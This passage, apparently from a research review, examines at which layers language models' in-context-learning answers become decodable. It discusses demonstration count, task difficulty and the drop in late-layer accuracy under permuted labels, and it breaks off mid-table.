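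The account explains how an answer can be present before a lens shows it. On prompts with twelve demonstrations, attention in the last six layers supplies nearly all of the final margin between the two labels. Attention in layers 22 to 30 looks up the label but directly supplies only about a fifth of the margin. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that look up the label affect the logits directly, so the gap is not universal.

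The earlier *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) outlined a similar process. The model encodes each text, merges it with its label, and then retrieves the labels of texts that resemble the question. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also describes three stages for completing patterns of three tokens. Some heads turn the tokens into abstract variables, others continue the pattern over those variables, and a third group retrieves the actual token.

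The lookup seems to conflict with the masking results, since Qwen's heads still attend to the demonstrations at 61% to 83% of the depth. The likely reason is that the tasks need different information from the prompt. To translate into French, a model only has to identify the target language from the demonstrations, whereas to answer "foo" it has to retrieve the word itself and determine which class it stands for. If this is right, masking the demonstrations from the middle layers onward should destroy performance with arbitrary labels but leave translation intact.

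### How the steps line up

The table lists these results in order of depth, along with the onset layers that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal measured. Layer numbers start at 1, except for GPT-J, whose layer number is given as published.

| What happens | Model | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a function vector triggers the task | GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 32% |
| Translation no longer needs attention to the demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 to 16 of 32 | 41% to 50% |
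| Lettered answers become decodable | Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Heads look up the matching label | Qwen3-4B-Base | 22 to 30 of 36 | 61% to 83% |
| Lettered answers become decodable | Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| Copying one vector switches the answer letter | Olmo 7B Instruct | 25 of 32 | 78% |
| The chosen letter's score rises most | Olmo 7B Instruct | 27 and 30 of 32 | 84% and 94% |

In Qwen, a single group of values in the twenty-fifth layer accounts for a quarter of the effect of exchanging the labels, and the same layer is the hard decision layer on multiple-choice questions. This overlap may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different versions of the model and different tasks.

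Interventions on other tasks also show a switch from question to answer. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) changed internal vectors in tasks about months, days and clock times. Changes based on the input had more effect in earlier layers, and those based on the output had more effect in later ones. The crossover came at nearly the same depth in all three tasks.

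Causal tests therefore support the individual steps, but the evidence linking them to the rise in accuracy is still mostly their timing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the demonstrations are no longer needed two to five layers before lettered answers become decodable, but the first layer was measured on translation and the second on multiple-choice questions. A direct test would use one task and block attention to the demonstrations in only the first few layers. If accuracy can't rise until the model has gathered the task from the demonstrations, the rise should then come later.

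## Do more demonstrations make the answer appear earlier?

Adding demonstrations to a prompt often raises a model's final accuracy, but there is little evidence that it makes accuracy rise at an earlier layer. The most direct experiment found no change in timing, but this is weak evidence because it covered only two small, old models and one translation task. The largest change occurs when going from no demonstrations to a few, and much of it reflects whether the model attempts the task at all.

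### Higher curves and earlier curves

Demonstrations could help the model answer more questions correctly, which would raise the plateau of the accuracy curve. They could also make accuracy rise at a lower layer. A researcher who records only the first layer where accuracy exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 50%, can mistake a higher plateau for an earlier rise. The table shows this with invented curves for four-option questions, where random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

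| Layer | One demonstration | Ten demonstrations, higher plateau | Ten demonstrations, earlier rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 14 | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| 15 | 25% | 25% | 34% |
| 16 | 28% | 31% | 40% |
| 17 | 34% | 43% | 49% |
| 18 | 40% | 55% | 52% |
| 19 | 49% | 73% | 55% |
| 20 | 52% | 79% | 55% |
| 21 | 55% | 85% | 55% |
| First layer above 50% | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Layer where half the rise is complete | 18 | 18 | 16 |

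Both curves for ten demonstrations pass 50% accuracy at layer 18, two layers before the curve for one demonstration. But only the "earlier rise" curve is shifted to earlier layers. The "higher plateau" curve is the one-demonstration curve stretched upward, so both of those curves are halfway through their rise at layer 18.

To correct for height, we can divide the rise so far by the total rise:

$$r(\ell) = \frac{\text{Acc}_\ell - \text{Acc}_{\text{start}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{plateau}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{start}}}.$$

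The onset is then the first layer where $r(\ell)$ reaches one half. Halawi and colleagues similarly looked for the first layer where the accuracy gap between correctly labelled and mislabelled demonstrations reaches half its final value.

Even the corrected measure can be misleading, because adding demonstrations may change which questions the model gets right. If the model can now answer some harder questions, and those answers settle at later layers, the halfway point could move later even though no individual answer does. It would be safer to compare only the questions that the model gets right with both the smaller and the larger number of demonstrations.

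Stronger evidence for an answer doesn't have to bring it forward. Suppose, as before, that the right answer's margin grows by $s$ at each layer and crosses zero at layer $t$. If the demonstrations add a constant $b$ to the margin at every layer, the crossing moves:

$$s(\ell - t) + b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ell = t - \frac{b}{s}.$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the right answer takes the lead two layers earlier. If the demonstrations double $s$ instead, the model becomes more confident after layer $t$, but the right answer still takes the lead at $t$.

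More demonstrations don't always raise the plateau, either. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five models with zero to eight demonstrations and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. Llama 3.3 70B did best with none, and its score fell from 0.91 to 0.64 with two. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with none to 0.86 with one, then fell back to 0.55 with eight. More demonstrations can therefore lower the whole curve, and onset measured with a fixed threshold would then appear later.

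### The direct test

Sia and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in their masking experiment, which blocks attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer upward. They had GPT-Neo-2.7B and BLOOM-3B translate from English to French without instructions. When the mask started in the middle layers, translation quality varied somewhat with the number of demonstrations. But performance levelled off at the same layer however many demonstrations they used.

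This is the best available evidence that the timing is fixed, but it concerns when the model stops depending on the demonstrations. That could happen at the same layer even if the answer became decodable earlier or later. The rise before the plateau could begin earlier without moving the plateau. The measurement is also coarse. Sia and colleagues place BLOOM's plateau at around layers 15 to 20, so they could easily miss a shift of a layer or two.

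Their experiments with instructions suggest that the contents of a prompt can affect how early a model stops needing the demonstrations. Given instructions but no demonstrations, GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored close to zero. But when the instructions stayed visible and only the demonstrations were hidden, the models reached their normal performance with the mask starting at an earlier layer. Presumably, the later layers could still use the instructions to get some of the information they would otherwise have needed from the demonstrations.

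If the plateau really is fixed, longer prompts offer larger savings. Sia and colleagues estimate the share of processing that a model could skip by dropping $K$ demonstrations after layer $r$ of $L$:

$$\text{saving} \approx \frac{L-r}{L} \cdot \frac{K}{K+1}.$$

The second factor is the demonstrations' share of the prompt, assuming each is as long as the question. Llama-3.1-8B nearly reaches its best translation score at layer 14 of 32, so the formula gives 47% with five demonstrations and 54% with 20. The 54% figure holds only if the model still needs just 14 layers to process 20 demonstrations, which Sia and colleagues didn't test on Llama.

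### Why more demonstrations give a cleaner task vector

Jiang and colleagues found that as the number of demonstrations grows, vectors for the same task become more alike and vectors for different tasks become more distinct. Their compression ratio, which compares the spread within tasks with the distance between them, falls at every layer. To explain this, they distinguish two ways a task vector can be imperfect.

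Let $h_i(K)$ be the vector from prompt $i$ with $K$ demonstrations of a task, taken at the most compressed layer. Let $\mu(K)$ be its average over many such prompts, and $\mu(\infty)$ the average that it would approach with unlimited demonstrations, which Jiang and colleagues call the ideal task vector. Then

$$h_i(K) = \mu(\infty) + \underbrace{\mu(K) - \mu(\infty)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{h_i(K) - \mu(K)}_{\text{variation between prompts}}.$$

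The bias is the error that all prompts with $K$ demonstrations share. Without demonstrations, the prompt "a →" is the same whether the task is to give the next letter or the uppercase form, so the model produces the same vector for both. Adding demonstrations moves the two tasks' average vectors apart. The other term is how far a single prompt's vector is from the average, for example because its demonstrations are unrepresentative.

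In DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the length of the bias and the variance between prompts both shrink roughly in proportion to $1/K$. Jiang and colleagues derive the same rate for a simplified model with one attention layer, where each demonstration is a single vector. Each demonstration contributes a term $a_i$, the question contributes $a_q$, and attention averages them:

$$h(K) = \frac{a_1 + \dots + a_K + a_q}{K+1}.$$

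The expected vector is therefore a mixture of the vector without demonstrations and the ideal one:

$$\mu(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\,\mu(0) + \frac{K}{K+1}\,\mu(\infty).$$

One demonstration leaves half of the original bias, four leave a fifth, and 15 leave a sixteenth. The variance falls at a similar rate, because averaging independent terms cancels much of their random variation. The terms are independent only for a fixed question, though, since each $a_i$ also depends on the question. Across different questions, some variance would remain however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

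The model also doesn't fully explain an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues lengthened prompts by repeating demonstrations. New demonstrations improved accuracy and compression, but repeated ones changed little, so prompt length alone can't explain the benefit. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that demonstrations are independent. But in the formula for $\mu(K)$, repeated demonstrations reduce the bias as much as new ones do. Either variation between prompts matters more in this experiment, or the simplified model leaves out something important about how attention handles repetition.

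Final accuracy often shows similar diminishing returns. On translation tasks, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports 9% accuracy with no demonstrations, then 43%, 61% and 68% with one, two and three. Adding a task vector raises these figures to 62%, 71%, 76% and 80%, so it helps less as the number of demonstrations grows. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* finds that more demonstrations produce more concentrated task vectors, which work better when inserted.

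None of this requires the task vector to form earlier. The theoretical argument uses a one-layer model, so it gives no basis for predicting a shift between layers. Jiang and colleagues report no shift in the most compressed layer as demonstrations are added. They also inserted the average of many task vectors into prompts without demonstrations. This worked best around the most compressed layer, and it worked better when the vectors came from prompts with more demonstrations. If extra demonstrations reduced the compression ratio by the same factor at every layer, its minimum would stay at the same layer. But they measured the $1/K$ decline only at the most compressed layer, so a small shift remains possible.

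### From no demonstrations to a few

Comparing prompts with and without demonstrations often can't show whether demonstrations make the answer appear earlier, because accuracy without demonstrations doesn't rise at any layer. For example, the prompt "I like this movie. Sentiment:" doesn't specify that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". If the model continues with "great", whole-vocabulary accuracy counts the answer as wrong, even though it fits the review's sentiment.

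Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, separate these two parts of the problem. They ask whether the vectors for positive and negative reviews fall into distinct groups (separability), and whether the groups differ along the direction that the unembedding reads (alignment). For two labels, let $S_\ell(u)$ be the share of questions at layer $\ell$ that a boundary perpendicular to direction $u$ puts on the correct side. Yang and colleagues prove that

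$$\text{Acc}_\ell \le \max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} S_\ell(u).$$

So no readout through the unembedding can be more accurate than the best direction for separating the labels. A readout matches that accuracy if the unembedding separates them along that direction and no other word scores higher than both labels.

They estimated separability with a trained probe on six classification datasets. In Llama2-70B with eight demonstrations, separability rises through the early layers and levels off, and then alignment rises sharply. Without demonstrations, separability is nearly as high, so much of the information needed to tell the classes apart is present either way. But alignment rises much less sharply, and final accuracy is about 80 points lower. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reproduces the same order, separability and then alignment, on three datasets.

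Yang and colleagues attribute the surge to induction heads, which attend to the labels in the demonstrations and copy them to the last position. Switching off the 10% of heads that best fit this pattern cut accuracy from 81% to 2.5%, mostly by disrupting alignment, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 79%. Without demonstrations, these heads have no labels to copy. But a steep rise doesn't always depend on demonstrations. Rana found one when instruction-tuned models answered plain factual questions.

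Halawi and colleagues' comparison is less affected by the missing labels, because their calibrated accuracy compares each label's probability with its usual value. They plot average accuracy by layer over 14 datasets for GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with and without demonstrations. But they use these plots to study mislabelled demonstrations and don't report an onset for the curve without demonstrations. Applying their half-the-final-gap measure to the two curves could show the layer where demonstrations start to help.

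*Not All Layers of LLMs Are Necessary During Inference* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) plots truncated accuracy for Llama2-7B with zero, one, two and three demonstrations. Sentiment accuracy reaches its final level by layer 24 of 32, while MMLU accuracy tends to keep improving with depth. The paper reports "a similar trend" in all four cases. This suggests that adding demonstrations doesn't change the timing dramatically, but the trends could still differ by several layers.

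### From four demonstrations to 24

Comparing a few demonstrations with many avoids the problem of a model that isn't attempting the task. Yang and colleagues did this with 4 to 24 demonstrations, in steps of four. The two phases appeared with every number of demonstrations. As demonstrations were added, separability hardly changed, but alignment improved steadily, and they describe its curves as "shifted versions of one another".

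Their description doesn't settle whether the answer appears earlier. Where a curve rises in a straight line, shifting it up looks the same as shifting it left. The two differ only at the flat ends, because only an upward shift raises the plateau. Final accuracy improves, so part of the change is upward. But if alignment is higher at each layer, some answers may also become the top prediction at an earlier layer, as in the example with a constant added to the margin. Yang and colleagues don't report an onset layer for each number of demonstrations, and a shift of two or three layers would be small in an 80-layer model.

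Choosing demonstrations that resembled the question, while keeping their number the same, also improved accuracy and alignment, and the two phases remained. Both adding demonstrations and choosing more relevant ones can therefore strengthen the later phase.

### Apparent evidence for an earlier answer

Fan and colleagues' early-exit results seem to contradict a fixed onset. One of their rules stops the model once the most likely token's probability exceeds the second most likely token's by more than 0.8. The table shows the resulting accuracy and the share of the full model's computation used. The model is probably Llama2-13B, judging by its accuracy.

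| Task | Accuracy without demonstrations | Accuracy with demonstrations | Computation without demonstrations | Computation with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5% | 47% | 91% | 84% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1% | 55% | 93% | 80% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 25% | 43% | 73% | 71% |
| Sentiment | 0% | 91% | 88% | 51% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0% | 69% | 78% | 71% |

With demonstrations, the model stops earlier on all five tasks, and on sentiment it needs little more than half of the computation. But without demonstrations it gets almost nothing right on four of the tasks, so the comparison is mostly between a model doing the task and one producing something else. The model has reasonable accuracy in both conditions only on SQuAD, where the difference in computation is only two percentage points.

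The rule also depends on a fixed confidence threshold of 0.8. If demonstrations make the model more confident at every layer after the answer becomes its top prediction, it will pass the threshold sooner even if the answer appears at the same layer. When Fan and colleagues used a trained classifier to decide when to stop, demonstrations reduced computation by about three points or less on every task except sentiment, where they reduced it by 24 points. The sentiment result is therefore the strongest hint that demonstrations make the answer appear earlier, but a fair test would need a comparison prompt that names the two labels but has no demonstrations.

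Layer-removal experiments give no consistent answer. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal left the model most accurate on a task. They recorded how many layers the model could lose while roughly keeping its original accuracy. With demonstrations, this number was higher on three tasks, lower on five and the same on one. For example, it rose from 11 to 15 on BIG-Bench but fell from 12 to 8 on Winogrande. These results are only indirect evidence about when the answer appears, because the removed layers can come from anywhere in the model and the original accuracy also changes with the prompt.

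Accuracy has therefore been shown to plateau at the same layer, give or take a few, regardless of the number of demonstrations only for GPT-Neo-2.7B and BLOOM-3B on English-to-French translation. For DeepSeek-Coder-7B on letter tasks and Llama2-70B on classification, more demonstrations clearly strengthen the representations, but whether they change the layer where the answer appears is unresolved. A better test would give a current open-weight model the same questions with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations, record the layer where each answer settles, and compare only the questions the model answers correctly at all five counts.

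## Does the kind of task change the layer at which the answer appears?

The kind of output a model has to produce clearly affects the layer at which the answer appears. Common function words become readable many layers before most facts do, and an extra step of arithmetic can delay an answer until the last few layers. Researchers disagree about whether harder questions of the same kind also take more layers. Some larger models seem to need more layers for longer chains of reasoning, but two studies with broader measures didn't find this effect.

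### Words and facts

Gupta and colleagues had models predict the next token of Wikipedia text. For each prediction, they recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's final choice first, and averaged these layers by part of speech. They did the same for MQuAKE, a set of factual questions, counting only correct answers. The table gives approximate averages for two 32-layer models.

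| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | close to 20 | close to 20 |
| One-token answer to a factual question | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

The figure for determiners probably exaggerates how early the model computes them. Early tuned-lens predictions are mostly very common tokens, so a lens that shows "the" at layer 1 will be right whenever the model's final prediction is "the". Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last layer at which each token moves into first place, and found a similar pattern. But that check can't rule out coincidental matches, because a prediction that stays the same through every layer also counts as settled from the start.

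Names are much rarer than determiners, so lucky guesses matter less for the factual questions. In three-token answers such as "New York City", Pythia's first token becomes the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the prompt. The tuned lens may also supply "City" from associations learned in its own training, so the model itself could reach the answer later than layer 12.

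Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token needs the most layers because the model also has to anticipate the rest of the name. Their results on wrong answers count against this. They used Gemini 2.5 to find wrong answers that were still factual claims and to mark where each one ended. Unlike correct answers, these did not need more layers when they were longer than one token, although they would require just as much anticipation. Rarity could explain both results. Tokenizers tend to split rare names into several pieces, so a correct long answer often requires less familiar knowledge, whereas a wrong one may just be a familiar name. This would also fit the very late onsets that Chelombitko and colleagues found for the names of mythological figures.

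### Family stories with two to ten steps

Determiners and place names differ in many ways besides difficulty. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) kept the form of the question fixed and varied the number of reasoning steps. In one of their two-step stories, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The prompt ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the next word should be "daughter".

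They generated 100 stories for each length from two to ten steps, with no irrelevant details. The answer is always one of 14 family words, each a single token, so the model has to produce it in one pass through the layers. They applied the logit lens at the last position in models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama), with up to 14 billion parameters.

In every model, the 14 family words together get a very high probability from around two thirds of the way through the layers. The exact depth is similar within a model family but differs between model families. It is earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models.

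In most of the smaller models, accuracy starts to rise at the same layer for short and long stories, though it reaches different levels and is poor overall. In four larger models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), accuracy starts to rise several layers earlier on the easier stories than on the harder ones.

This is some evidence that larger models use more layers for longer chains, but it has two weaknesses. Curth and colleagues compared the curves by eye, without correcting for their different heights. Stories with more steps are also longer, so the delay could come from the length of the prompt. The position of information in a prompt may also matter by itself. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, gave a model several documents and a question that only one of them answered. Moving that document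 to the middle of a long prompt hardly changed the layer at which the right answer first ranked top, but the answer took more layers to settle. Kongmanee describes these results as preliminary.

### Following one relation through the layers

Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to find the layer at which each relation in a story reaches the last position. They took stories containing only brothers and sisters and changed one relation in each so that the correct answer became "uncle" or "aunt". They then ran the model on the changed story, replacing the vector at one layer and one position with the vector from the original story.

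Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of its new answer. The recovery score is

$$\text{Rec} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}\right).$$

A score of 0 means restoring the vector did nothing, and 1 means it brought back the full original margin. If $\Delta$ is 3 in the original story, −2 in the changed one and 1 after patching, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The score falls at the changed word as the information moves to other positions, and rises at the last position as the information arrives there.

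In longer stories, the information generally leaves the changed word at an earlier layer. It also starts to reach the last position earlier on average, which could leave more layers for working out the answer. The patching results therefore suggest that models handle longer chains by starting earlier, while the lens results suggest that the answer appears later. Both could be true, which would mean that the model uses more layers for the harder story.

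However, the earlier departure may simply be due to longer stories having more words after the changed one. A model reads from left to right, so its computation at an early relation can't depend on the story's length. But the later words can pick up the changed word's information in early layers, and patching the original word at a later layer would then be too late to undo the change. The earlier arrival at the last position is also less robust, because it disappeared when Curth and colleagues used stories with a wider range of relations.

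### Training on the stories

Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories to see whether models can learn to use more layers for harder ones. They either applied LoRA to the attention parts or updated all the weights. The models learned to solve new stories of up to ten steps with both methods, but the layer-wise results differed.

| | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
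| Layer where family words become readable | About the same as before | Much earlier, especially in larger models |
| Accuracy on harder stories rises later | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Performance on stories of 11 to 15 steps | Holds up | Gets worse |
| Perplexity of GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text (14.2 before) | 14.5 | Over 1,000 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the last row shows that the fully trained model could no longer model ordinary language. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model needs some layers for general processing, such as combining word fragments in the early layers, which leaves fewer for a long chain of relations. A model that loses its other abilities can use those layers for the chain too. The researchers suggest that it then has no layers left for stories longer than those it trained on, which might explain why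 it fails on them.

Patching gave clearer results after training than before. With both methods, the models started mixing information between positions at earlier layers for longer stories and finished at later ones. This happened even in the LoRA models, whose accuracy curves rose at similar layers for all lengths. An accuracy curve can therefore fail to show a change in how many layers the model uses.

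### Two studies that found no effect of difficulty

Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder problems make more use of the later layers. They skipped a layer while the model processed the first part of a text, then measured how much this changed the computations at later tokens. Calling the size of that change $e_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, they defined a depth score as the average layer number, weighted by importance:

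$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell \, e_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} e_\ell}.$$

The score rises if later layers become more important. It stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and across MQuAKE questions that required different numbers of facts. Each level had 20 examples.

They also looked at individual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the vector at one position with an uninformative average. In a multi-step arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model had worked through the steps one after another, numbers needed for later steps should have mattered in later layers.

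Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared three tasks: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AIME 2024 (a high-school mathematics competition). They marked a transition in each model in three ways:

- **Direction:** the layer where updates to the residual stream switch from mostly erasing what is there to mostly strengthening it.
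- **Divergence:** the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum.
- **Overlap:** the layer where the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first overlap by more than 0.3.

Each cell gives the layer for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME, in that order, with layers numbered from 1.

| Model | Direction | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
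| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | 18, 21, 19 | 26, 26, 26 | 27, 27, 27 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | 28, 31, 31 | 41, 41, 43 | 46, 46, 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | 44, 47, 47 | 61, 58, 60 | 62, 60, 61 |

The transition does not consistently shift to later layers on harder tasks. In the 32B model, it comes three layers later on AIME than on HellaSwag by one measure, but one layer earlier by the other two. Hu and colleagues also tested versions of these models trained to write long chains of reasoning, and found no increase in depth in those versions either.

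The measures are too crude to rule out a small effect of task. For the 32B model, changing the definition of the transition moves it from 69% to 97% of the depth, far more than changing the task does. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability. In one small reasoning model, the divergence measure puts the transition at layer 21 on HellaSwag, layer 2 on GSM8K and layer 25 on AIME.

### Hard problems and hard tokens

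The disagreement arises partly because a hard problem may contain few hard tokens. Csordás and Hu averaged over the tokens of an answer, whereas Curth and colleagues looked at one token that had to give the whole result. Many words in a written solution are easy to predict, however hard the problem is. If 5 tokens in a 100-token solution are hard, and each settles six layers later in a harder problem, the average moves by only 0.3 layers.

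Writing out the steps can also make individual tokens easier to predict. A model that has already written "12 × 4 = 48" can read 48 from its context when the next step requires it. Hu and colleagues similarly attribute the success of reasoning models to longer texts rather than deeper computation at each token.

The depth score is also limited because it counts only effects on future tokens. In Csordás and colleagues' experiments, layers in the second half barely affected future tokens but still mattered for the current one. If a late layer finished a hard calculation for the word about to be written, the depth score would barely reflect it.

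However, averaging can't explain the whole disagreement. Curth and colleagues applied some of the earlier measures to their own stories and got mixed results for the pretrained models. The layers' contributions to the residual stream sometimes looked slightly larger for longer stories when averaged over all positions, but not at the last position alone, where averaging couldn't hide a difference. These measures may be poor at detecting extra reasoning steps, or the pretrained models may take few of them.

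A broader result supports the second possibility. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports that a language model's loss is inversely proportional to its depth. It proposes that many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors instead of building on one another's results. Averaging independent errors would produce that pattern, because the mean squared size of the averaged error is inversely proportional to the number of errors averaged. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so predicting a few tokens could still require a sequence of steps.

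Differences in training may explain why the studies disagree. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, and these used more layers for later steps, while a fine-tuned Llama mostly didn't. They examined only four examples, but the result resembles what Curth and colleagues found when they updated all the weights. It suggests that the transformer architecture lets models use more layers on harder problems, even if general language models make little use of this ability.

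### Ordinary addition, then one more

An artificial task provides the clearest case of a later step using later layers. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models demonstrations such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". To match the pattern, the model has to add the numbers and then add one more, giving 7. Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers, answered correctly 86% of the time with 16 demonstrations.

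Ye and colleagues used the logit lens to compare off-by-one prompts with prompts whose demonstrations showed ordinary addition. The scores for the two candidate answers, 6 and 7, hardly differ between the prompts until about layer 26 (counting from 1). After layer 39, the scores for the off-by-one prompt shift sharply towards 7. The model therefore completes the switch in about the last 7% of its layers, although both answers are single digits.

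They traced the extra step to a group of attention heads, and propose the following account:

1. At each demonstration's equals sign, the model anticipates the ordinary sum, such as 2 for "1+1".
2. At the answer actually given, 3, some heads look back at the equals sign and record the mismatch.
3. At the final equals sign, six heads in layers 26, 33, 37 and 40 retrieve that information and push the answer up by one.

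To test this account, they replaced those six heads' outputs with their outputs on an ordinary-addition prompt. Accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The model can therefore compute the ordinary sum without the heads that add one.

Each head contributes a different part of the change. One raises the score of the next number up, for example, while another raises the scores of all larger digits. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of these heads and three weaker ones to simple prompts such as "2=2, 3=", the combined outputs favoured the next number. This suggests that the heads encode the operation of adding one to whatever number is present. For this operation to work on "3+3=", the sum has to be available by the time the model applies it.

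The extra step also comes late in other models. The corresponding heads are in layers 24 and 27 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, and in the last two or three layers of Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B. In Llama-2, they don't overlap with the heads that Todd and colleagues found for simpler tasks, which are all in the first 20 layers. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model uses the late heads when a task has a second step that depends on the result of the first.

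The same six heads in Gemma help with other shifted answers, including multiple-choice questions where the model has to give the letter after the correct one. Gemma could apply a simple shift late in the network, but it did worse when it first had to determine whether the shift was needed. In base-8 addition, for example, the ordinary sum needs correcting only when a digit reaches 8, and Gemma usually left it uncorrected in those cases.

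### Uncertain answers

A question can also be hard because the model doesn't know the answer. Kim and colleagues treated wrong answers as a sign of this uncertainty, and found that they settled only slightly later than right ones. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation between being wrong and settling late ranged from 0.01 on HellaSwag to 0.48 on the science questions in SciQ. Most of the study's correlations were below 0.3, and even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in when answers settle.

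In some models, the delay was larger on datasets where the model did well. Kim and colleagues compared the delay with Cohen's kappa, which is accuracy adjusted for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

The relationship was statistically significant in two of the five models and narrowly missed significance in a third. The researchers interpret this as preliminary evidence that more competent models adapt their processing to uncertainty.

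Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model can reliably answer 20% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It scores 40%, and half of its right answers are guesses. If it can reliably answer 80%, it scores 85%, and only about 6% of its right answers are guesses. If guesses always settled two layers later than reliable answers, wrong answers would settle an average of one layer later than right ones in the first case and nearly 1.9 layers later in the second. The delay would grow with accuracy even though the model handled uncertainty in the same way.

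### When the answer is known and when it can be written

These mixed results might make sense if the format of an answer determines when the model can write it out, while its content determines when the model could know it. The answer would then become readable at whichever layer comes later:

$$\ell_{\text{readable}} = \max(\ell_{\text{format}},\ \ell_{\text{content}}).$$

For example, suppose a model can convert its choice into a letter only from layer 18 onward. If it computes the content of the answer by layer 12 for an easy question and by layer 16 for a moderate one, both answers appear at layer 18. If a hard question takes until layer 22, its answer appears at layer 22. Difficulty would therefore change the accuracy curve only when the model computes the content after layer 18.

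This would explain why accuracy rises at nearly the same layer across different multiple-choice datasets, and why right and wrong answers settle at similar layers. It also fits the patching results of Wiegreffe and colleagues, who found that the information that determines the letter was present before the letter's score rose most. Off-by-one addition would be a case where the content appears last, because the digit format is the same as in ordinary addition but the model doesn't have the right number until it has added one.

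The evidence from other tasks is less direct. Rana found a smaller jump for sports, and Sia and colleagues found different layers for the two directions of translation and for code generation, but neither finding separates the format of the answer from its content.

The family stories pose a problem for this explanation. If the format alone determined when family words could appear, their total probability should rise at the same layer for every story, because that total doesn't depend on which word is correct. In the four larger models, however, it rises several layers later for harder stories, along with accuracy. Perhaps a model starts to favour family words only once it represents a particular relation. The two layers in the formula would then depend on each other, and we couldn't tell from a late rise in accuracy whether the model was still working out the relation or had worked it out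 but not yet converted it into a word.

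## Why does accuracy sometimes fall again in the later layers?

The drop in accuracy in the later layers is clearest when the demonstrations in the prompt have wrong labels. Applying the logit lens to the middle layers then gives more correct answers than the full model does, partly because attention heads in the later layers copy the wrong labels. Without a misleading prompt, the known declines are mostly small, and some may come from scoring answers against the whole vocabulary.

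### False labels and the critical layer

Halawi and colleagues discovered this effect by giving language models up to 40 demonstrations from 14 text-classification datasets. They wrote two versions of each prompt, one with correct labels and one with the labels permuted, so that all examples of one class carried the label of another. In a prompt about news topics, for example, every sports article might be labeled "Business" and every business article "Science". They scored the models' answers to both versions against the true labels, using calibrated accuracy.

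The accuracy curves for correct and permuted labels nearly coincide in the early layers, then separate at the "critical layer". In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the gap reaches half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy tends to keep rising with correct labels and to fall with permuted ones. The pattern appeared in all 11 models tested, including three instruction-tuned ones. With permuted labels, Llama2-7B did better on all 14 datasets when stopped after layer 19 of 32.

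They also switched off the later layers in three models, either entirely or only their attention or MLP parts. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets.

| Model and cut | Labels | Full model | Later layers off | Only later attention off | Only later MLPs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, after layer 16 of 28 | Permuted | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| | Correct | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
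| GPT2-XL, after layer 30 of 48 | Permuted | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
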